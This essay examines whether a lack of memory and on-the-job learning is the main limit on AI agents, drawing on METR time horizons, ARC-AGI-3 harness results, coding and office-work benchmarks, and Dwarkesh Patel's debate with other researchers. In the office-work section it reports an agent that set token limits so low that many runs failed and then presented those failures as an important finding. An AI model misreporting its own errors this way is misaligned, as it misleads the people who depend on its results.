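Google has published the most detailed plan for this kind of learning, but Search Engine Journal reports that Google's post gives no information about deployment or which Google models might use the method. The experiments used facts from prepared documents, not from users' chats. The article's writer expects Google to adopt something similar, and says he would be wrong if no Google model announcement mentions such updates within about 18 months.

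## How much memory matters for long tasks

Language models can now finish much longer tasks than before, even though their weights normally stay fixed after release. If memory contributed to this growth, it was through longer contexts, better use of them, and notes and summaries stored outside the model. But models have also been making fewer mistakes at each step, which lets them finish longer tasks even without better memory.

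### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives them tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent takes.

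METR (2026) re-estimated these horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) had one of 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

The new figures cover only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is now hard to follow for the models with the longest horizons.

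The trend can't be used to separate the effect of memory from other causes because too much changes between one model and the next. A newer model usually has more training, reasons better, makes better use of its context and runs in a better harness. Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at finding items in long texts, but it was also better at most other things.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both have context windows of 200,000 tokens, yet the newer model's time horizon is more than five times as long. A larger window therefore can't explain the increase. Opus 4.5 may still have used the same window better, so the comparison doesn't rule out memory as a cause.

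### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p to the power n. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps H that the agent completes half the time:

$$p^{H} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
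|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When errors are rare, the horizon H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5%, for example, adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps but doubles the length of task an agent can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that horizons can grow exponentially even while gains in accuracy per step keep shrinking. Exponential growth in METR's data therefore doesn't require a breakthrough in memory.

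By the same arithmetic, a full context can greatly shorten an agent's horizon. If an agent is 99.9% accurate per step with a short context and 99.5% accurate with a nearly full one, working in the nearly full context cuts its horizon from 693 steps to 138. A more realistic agent would get worse gradually. If its error rate started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps as the context filled, its horizon would be about 286 steps.

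Compaction every 100 steps would return this agent's error rate to 0.1% each time. With perfect summaries, the horizon would rise to about 470 steps. But if each summary had a 10% chance of dropping something needed for the task, the horizon would be about 300 steps, barely better than letting the context fill up.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often recover, as when a coding agent runs its program, sees an error message and fixes the mistake. If it caught and repaired 90% of its errors, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would have a horizon of 693 steps instead of 69. Recovery also depends partly on memory, because an agent that has lost track of what it already tried may repeat the same bad fix. Errors are not independent either, since an early misunderstanding can make all the later steps wrong.

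The model is still good enough for a rough bound. Suppose a share m of an agent's errors come from missing or badly used memory. Perfect memory would then multiply its horizon by

$$\frac{1}{1-m}$$

If memory causes a fifth of the errors, fixing it lengthens the time horizon by only a quarter. To explain the whole increase from 60 minutes to 320, memory would have to cause at least 81% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors, and Opus 4.5 would have to make no memory errors. If METR's March correction lowered the 320-minute figure by the full 20%, the share would be 77%. Either share seems too high for METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained and need no knowledge of what happened last month. Fewer errors of other kinds probably explain a large part of the growth.

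### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured how long models can follow a plan when they are given both the plan and the knowledge it requires. They put a dictionary in the context that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The largest models in the main experiment did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

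By the formula above, this means the model's accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per step, well below its accuracy on the first step. Part of the drop could come from the longer context, and part from the model's own earlier mistakes in that context. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

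Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone hurt their performance, and adding errors to the history hurt it further. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors made them worse too. The team calls this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text's existing pattern, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

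These models did worse with a complete record of past work than with a shorter one. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the problem, but asking the models to check their answers didn't fully solve it. A harness that saves everything an agent has done may therefore make the agent more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push models toward the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The test harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn independently. Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning in this form may be less of a problem. But the team also found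 it in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online.

Another experiment measured how many words a model could receive at once and still give the correct total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each word counts as one step, GPT-5's accuracy was about 99.99% per step and Claude's about 99.95%. Both models had all the information in context, so a better store of facts would not have closed the gap between them.

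Written reasoning is a form of short-term memory, because the model can write down an intermediate total and read it again. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than a few numbers without written reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 handled over a hundred. But models have also improved at solving problems without it, and that improvement can't come from rereading their own notes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, tested Astra on problems it had to answer with no chain of thought. The post estimates Astra's 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human time, but the plausible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly all the problems. The same researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's horizon here is not comparable to METR's horizons, because the tasks differ.

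### One model in two harnesses

The best way to measure the effect of memory is to keep the model fixed and change only what it can carry forward. A comparison published on 3 September 2026 comes close to this, using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark puts a model in a series of small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out how the game behaves and then win. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people who played the same levels, so having to rediscover a rule lowers the score even if the model wins.

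ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two harnesses on a non-public set of games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

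| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score in each column, but the two come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 at low. More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but barely with the other one. One possible explanation is that a model that can't keep its earlier reasoning has to redo it before every move, and low effort doesn't allow enough reasoning for that. ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort also scored worse than none, but a model without private reasoning may put more of its thinking into its notes, which are kept.

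In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

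OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games with retained reasoning and compaction, which let the model use its earlier conclusions without working them out again. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter, counting only games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

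Changing the harness closed much more of the gap to a full score for Astra than for Sol. Sol was 86.7 points short, and the new settings recovered 25 points, or 29% of the gap. Astra at max effort was 37.3 points short, and the change of harness recovered 96% of the gap. The two models played different games, so these shares are only roughly comparable. They suggest that Sol had other weaknesses that better memory could not fix, and that these had mostly gone by the time of Astra, which was held back on these games almost entirely by losing its own reasoning.

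Newer models also improved a great deal without OpenAI's context management. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Sol scored 7.8%, apparently on the same set, and Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. These gains still partly reflect memory, because Astra wrote unusually good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. When a model chooses better what to write down, its memory improves without any change to the harness, as seems to have happened with the newer models that played *Pokémon Red*.

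The gap between the harnesses is strong evidence that keeping track of its own reasoning helps a model within a task. Astra had notes in both cases, so the gap doesn't show the effect of having no memory at all. OpenAI and ARC Prize also changed both retained reasoning and compaction, and neither has published scores with retained reasoning alone, which would show how much each contributes. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so part of the gap may come from putting Astra in conditions it wasn't trained for. A model trained from the start to rely on visible notes might lose less without retained reasoning.

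ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats all companies alike and that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its own settings match how people use its products. For a comparison with human players, OpenAI's settings seem fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But this memory lasts for only one game, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent could carry what it learned through months of work.

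### Breakdowns in a long simulation

Other long tasks fail in ways that are harder to blame on a small memory. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Some runs made a good profit, but every model had runs that failed, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest one tested. Typically the agent misunderstood the state of its business, for example by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then went off on a tangent or gave up.

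Backlund and Petersson conclude that a full context did not directly cause the breakdowns, because the agents usually stopped making progress well after their contexts had filled. The timing rules out an immediate collapse when the context fills, but it is weaker evidence against memory failures in general, since an agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later. A false belief about a delivery could also start as a bad note. A more convincing test would be to restore the correct state of the business just before a breakdown and see whether the agent carried on normally. The models tested are also old, and current ones are much better at long tasks.

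### Code that gets worse as it grows

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can keep extending their own work. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. If the agent wrote its first version only for Python, it has to rewrite much of it instead of simply adding the new languages.

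None of the 15 models fully solved a single problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. The code also got worse in ways that the tests did not measure. To track this, the team gave each function a mass based on its complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through it, and its length:

$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

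The paper defines structural erosion as the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of writing a shared function. Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human projects, but much more slowly, by a median of 0.005 per saved change compared with an average of 0.026 per stage for the agents.

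Missing memory may contribute to this failure alongside poor judgement, because each stage starts without the conversation from earlier ones. The agent sees the new requirements and the existing code, but has to guess why it made its earlier choices. Human programmers remember some of their reasons and can ask a colleague about the rest.

GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages, but at nearly half of those it failed at least one test from an earlier stage. An agent with a record of the earlier requirements might have avoided some of these failures. At the other 71.9% of stages, GPT-5.5 failed at least one new test. Poor code from earlier stages may have caused some of those failures, but a larger memory wouldn't by itself have repaired that code.

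Instructions didn't help much either. When Orlanski and colleagues told the agents to avoid bloated and overcomplicated code, the first version was much cleaner, but in most cases quality then declined at about the same rate as without the instructions. Rerunning the benchmark and giving the agents their earlier conversations or a file of design notes would show how much of the decline comes from starting afresh each time.

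### Tests on real work

Ordinary office work gives similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks their organisation does regularly, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the token limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

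Astra had everything it needed to notice the mistake, so storage was not the problem. Fable 5.1 likewise produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to work from, while an experienced Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. By the rough test of putting the missing information in the context, more stored examples would probably not have helped Fable. Practice with feedback from colleagues might have helped, but that is closer to learning a skill than to remembering a fact.

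Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI on 17 November, repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees. However, the standard is within reach for at least one task, a chart-making task that Hong and colleagues had already removed from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

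As models improve, their mistakes seem to shift from finding information to using it. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, is based on projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. According to *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (The Decoder, June 2026), weaker models often missed the relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, the top model, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Better search would help the weaker models most, but the stronger ones might gain more from something like a wiki that records connections between files in advance.

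Progress on paid freelance projects is faster but harder to interpret. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Fable 5. The new models also had better harnesses, so, as with METR's trend, the increase can't be credited to the models alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of tests. If it used the same harness as Fable 5, the difference between the models alone nearly doubled the score.

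All these tests probably understate the value of lasting memory, because they supply most of what a worker would need to know. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer can draw a floor plan from a written brief on the first day. Someone who manages a building for years also has to know which contractor did poor work last spring and why the owner rejected an earlier plan, and a benchmark made of separate projects doesn't test this knowledge.

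## The argument that missing memory is the main obstacle to general AI

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that language models won't become general AI, or AGI, until they can learn on the job. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than a hundred hours of trying to get models to help produce his podcast. He had them tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him, and rated their work at about five out of ten. What bothered him was that no amount of feedback raised the five. His argument has four premises:

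1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.
2. Language models don't improve in this way after release.
3. Longer contexts, written notes and training on particular tasks can't make up for this.
4. A real solution is years away.

Patel concluded that if all AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stalled completely, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate it within five years.

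The second premise is true of the weights, as earlier sections explained, but only partly true of the whole system. Patel himself found that after he had rewritten the first four paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions for the fifth, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a system can keep such improvements between sessions without changing the weights.

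### The saxophone students

Patel's case against notes rests on a thought experiment. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes instructions about what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. After each failure, the teacher improves the instructions. Patel thinks no student would learn this way, and that users have no other way of teaching language models.

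This is convincing about the saxophone, which requires fine control of breath and fingers that words barely describe, but less so about language models, because the students start with no skill and the models start with a great deal. If a professional saxophonist replaced another in a band, a few pages about the band's tempos and the leader's dislikes would help her a lot, because she can already play.

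Patel's own essay example looks more like the professional's situation. A model that writes well after seeing four corrected paragraphs could probably already write in that style and only lacked evidence of what Patel wanted. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested collecting such corrections and putting them in the context at the start of every session.

Patel also complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction had dropped the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as a human programmer would. That should work when someone knows which reasons will matter later, but it doesn't help with the many small adjustments that an experienced editor makes without noticing.

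### Whether very long contexts are too expensive

If summaries lose too much information, a model could keep the full record of its work in its context. Patel argued in a July 2025 interview that this would take too much computation because the arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the context length, according to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). At that rate, a billion tokens would need 250,000 times as much arithmetic as 2 million.

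That is right for the original transformer reading the whole record at once. But an employee's record grows a little each day, and prompt caching, sparse attention and smaller caches greatly reduce the computing resources needed to process each addition. NVIDIA reports that TTT-E2E, a form of test-time training, takes the same time per token at any context length and is 35 times faster than full attention at 2 million tokens. However, NVIDIA tested TTT-E2E only on models with up to 3 billion weights, and it has the same copying limit as other methods that use a fixed-size state.

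The number of tokens a job requires matters as much as the cost of each token. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that someone who reads 30,000 tokens and thinks in words for six hours each day takes in or produces roughly 100,000 tokens a day. That comes to 12.5 million tokens over six months, or about 125 working days. Recording the person's screen at two screenshots a second, with 250 tokens per screenshot, would take 14.4 million tokens per eight-hour day and 1.8 billion over six months.

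With a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the text record would take about 11 GB and the screen recording 1.6 TB. The text record looks feasible, although it is more than ten times longer than today's usual context windows. Whether it would be enough depends on how much of the job's know-how ever appears in words.

### Which jobs depend on know-how that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but can't easily put into words. Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, with an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel responds that each laboratory prepares slides differently, and that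 it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's version of one small task, which a person can learn from a colleague in an afternoon.

A lot of what experienced employees know, however, could be written down but hasn't been. The building manager in the last section knew which contractor did poor work last spring, and one line in a file would pass that on. Writing it down takes a person time but takes an agent very little. Such knowledge supports Patel's first premise, since the manager acquired it on the job, but not his third.

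Software is the main test case, because programmers keep so much in writing and can check their code by running it. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that users of Claude Code seldom complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that a codebase is a form of external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view, reasoning that if reading the codebase gives a model what a new programmer takes six months to learn, the model has acquired that knowledge from its context.

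Both points seem right. Coding shows that context can replace months of learning when the relevant knowledge is written down, but it is weak evidence about jobs where that knowledge isn't recorded. Even in coding, some knowledge was evidently missing in 2025. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well got about 20% less done with AI tools, though they felt more productive. One plausible reason is that the developers knew things about the code that weren't available to the tools. The tools in the study are now old, so the result shows little about current ones.

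Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thinks something other than missing memory limits AI on most useful tasks. At the time, AI systems couldn't match what a human programmer did in three hours, which is too short for anyone to gain much experience. He thought they failed because they were poor agents or got confused. Progress since then fits his view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes large gains on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and its author nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. Those gains came without models that learn on the job. However, he limits the claim about software to tasks that need few new ideas, so it doesn't extend to a job like that of Patel's editor.

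One of Patel's arguments fits poorly with his first premise. To show that slow adoption can't explain AI's small economic effect, he quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and experienced immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. If they are useful in their first week, most of their value comes from general skill they brought with them rather than from local knowledge. Patel could answer that they become useful so soon because they learn fast.

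### Better notes and frequent new models

Some people think ordinary improvements will give models most of the benefits of learning on the job. They call this approach prosaic continual learning. After each task, an agent would add short memories to the notes that are always in its context and save the details in files.

Suppose an agent's context holds a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, that takes 500 days. By then, the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. Notes are easier to transfer than personal weights because a new model can read an old model's files, while the developer would have to train each user's adjustments into it again.

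Supporters say notes have worked badly so far because writing them is hard. The agent has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and how that copy will react to the notes. Developers could train this skill directly. After a task, the model would write notes, and new copies would use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. Training would reward notes that helped on average and penalise long ones. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note.

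Anthropic's experiments give this approach some support, since newer Claude models took much better notes with the same simple tools. But *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that notes did not help models learn the weak patterns in company filings, though the models it tested were small. What the biologist does with her slides seems close to this kind of pattern recognition.

Mowshowitz goes further than most supporters. He is confident he could get a robot to play the saxophone if he had millions of tokens of instructions, plus tools and the freedom to write programs. The robot would be running a program rather than using a skill the model had acquired, but many firms wouldn't care about the difference. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he says of continual learning, "We don't need it as such." He bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video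 editor's tasks, with copious notes and some continuing supervision, if it were given as much attention over six months as a new editor gets.

This bet doesn't quite contradict Patel. A system that can do most of a job's tasks may still be far from doing the whole job, and supervising it takes up an employer's time. Mowshowitz similarly predicts that, given ten years to adapt, existing systems could automate a majority of the tasks in digital office work. Even then, an economy could lose less than a quarter of its white-collar jobs, because people would do the remaining tasks and take on new ones.

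Newer models have also helped more than Patel's first essay suggests. He rated models five out of ten in June 2025, and by February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven out of ten at finding the best clips in a transcript. The ratings are casual, but they suggest that new releases improved the tool about as much in eight months as feedback might improve a junior employee. Patel still hired people for the work because he could teach them, unlike the model.

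### Training for each task

Developers already use reinforcement learning in simulated environments to train models on particular kinds of work, such as using a spreadsheet or a web browser. Patel sees this as evidence for his view. In the December essay, he argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. His human editors became very good without anyone building an environment for each part of their work.

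The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. A developer might build in common skills simply because teaching them once is cheaper than having every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast page suggested another possibility, that practice in enough different environments teaches a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments also pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. If they do, the expensive training before release is a route to the ability to learn on the job that Patel wants.

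Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more closely than Patel thinks. An employee notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. A model could do the same using outside feedback and its own judgement. Models currently judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and says both are shrinking. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

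### Predictions of a solution

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models but pointed out that the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier.

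Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet on it happening sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of it happening by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a better learner. But such a system wouldn't need to do so alone. If it wrote all the code and ran the experiments for human researchers, ten years of ordinary progress might take two or three. The technologist Vitalik Buterin said that a limitation of this kind can seem permanent until someone finds a trick, such as reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which made models much better at mathematics.

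Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but he didn't say what the evidence was. In the February 2026 interview, he told Patel there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. He described learning from context as a weaker, shorter-lived version of how a person learns on the job. He said that training on longer contexts and serving them was an engineering problem. He guessed that an AI editor as good as Patel's human one was one to three years away. He thought it would study past interviews and edits, read the audience's comments and question the staff, but that it first needed to become more reliable at using a computer.

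Patel objected that growth in context windows had slowed after 2023 and that models perform worse when the window is full. The first objection still holds, but OpenAI's later results with GPT-6 Astra weaken the second, at least for finding items in a text.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The evidence published by mid-November doesn't support this if a solution means a released model that keeps learning by updating its weights. Google's post on its sleep method gave no release plans, and Anthropic's November account of agent memory covers only changes to files.

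Douglas has a better case if useful notes count, given Anthropic's results with note-taking and dreaming. But even these results fall well short of what an employee can do after six months on the job, and "satisfying" is so vague that he could defend almost any outcome. Ali Behrouz, who led Google's work on Nested Learning, doubted at the start of the year that his own results would be enough.

### What Patel changed his mind about

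In his December essay, Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. The midpoint of that range, 2030 to 2035, is very close to his earlier estimate of 2032. His view of how it will arrive changed more. In June, he expected models to become hugely more valuable once someone solved the problem, although he thought a broken early version would come first. By December, he expected gradual progress like that of in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He also expected competitors to soon copy the first company to make a start.

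He also predicted that in 2026 developers would release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. Anthropic's dreaming feature is at least a partial version of this, though its name suggests that the company is marketing it as memory.

More importantly for the claim that memory is the main obstacle, Patel also expects that by 2030, developers will have made significant progress on continual learning but AI will still not have automated all knowledge work. He imagines saying then that something else is missing. He defends moving the goalposts on the grounds that earlier solutions, such as general understanding and reasoning, also turned out not to be enough. But if he expects further obstacles, continual learning may be only the most visible of several.

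In August 2026, Patel restated his view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He still doesn't think AI can do whole jobs as well as people if it can only pass text files from one session to the next. His saxophone analogy now has an endless queue of students, and he claims that no series of notes could let any of them play well on the first try. He gives no new date and treats continual learning as still to come.

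### A score of zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tried to measure how far models were from general intelligence. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and used a theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means learning new things from recent experience and keeping them.

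The score is zero because the test counts only what the model itself retains between sessions. The paper treats a huge context window as working memory, which is a separate ability, and describes using one in place of long-term storage as a workaround that hides the gap. It calls long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

The most natural objection is that people don't use GPT-5 in this form. ChatGPT already had saved memories in 2025, and an agent with a folder of notes could answer many questions about the previous week. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that notes don't fix the model's own lack of long-term memory. This returns to the disagreement over whether to judge the model or the whole system, and a firm hiring an AI worker would mostly care about the system.

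The equal weights are also hard to justify, and they don't by themselves support the claim that memory is the main obstacle. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of 100, and memory storage accounted for 10 of those points, or 23%. Memory is the main obstacle only if a zero in one ability limits what the others can achieve. That may be true of a job that lasts for years, but it is plainly false of a two-hour programming task. The ten abilities also come from a theory of how human minds differ, and a machine that can read a whole archive in minutes may not need the same combination.

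### Learning more from each example

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the importance of continual learning on the podcast in November 2025. But he said the underlying problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first.

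A simple formula shows why memory wouldn't fix this. Suppose a learner's error rate falls with the number of examples n as

$$E(n) = E(1)\,n^{-b}$$

Halving the error then takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples. An employee with b = 0.5 who has learned from 10 corrections needs 40 in total to halve the remaining errors. At ten corrections a week, that takes a month. A model with b = 0.1 needs 10,240 corrections, which would take almost twenty years at the same rate. Perfect memory would let the model keep every correction, but it wouldn't change b. These values are invented, and real learning curves are less regular, but the example shows how a system could remember everything and still learn slowly.

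Many copies could make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. Ten thousand copies that each get one correction would together collect ten thousand corrections in the time one copy takes to get one. Pooling helps with skills that many workplaces share, such as filling in a standard tax form, but not with a task that only one laboratory has. This is why Patel's macrophage example is harder to answer than the saxophone example.

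Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer list of problems on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He thought AGI was about a decade away because models lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well, among other weaknesses. He also criticised reinforcement learning as inefficient, since a model may get only one signal about success after a very long attempt. However, Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

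Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI takes the opposite view to Sutskever's. He says continual learning distracts researchers because it is so interesting, and he expects simply scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Improved results on tests of long tasks give his view some support. But scaling has so far relied on enormous amounts of data, so it shows little about how well a model could learn from ten corrections.

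### Whether a model can learn to learn by imitation

Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, doubts for a more basic reason that current methods will produce continual learners. Language models get most of their abilities by learning to predict what people write, which amounts to imitating them. To imitate a skilled person today, a model needs to learn what that person would do in each situation. Imitating the same person after ten more years of practice is much harder, because their actions will depend on everything they learn in those years.

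A program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself and adjusting its weights after every game. A second network could learn to copy the program's moves from its first million games. To copy the moves the program will make after ten million games, the second network would have to work out what the program would learn in the nine million games between. The only obvious way to do this is to run the same learning process, and a network with fixed weights can store the results only in its context.

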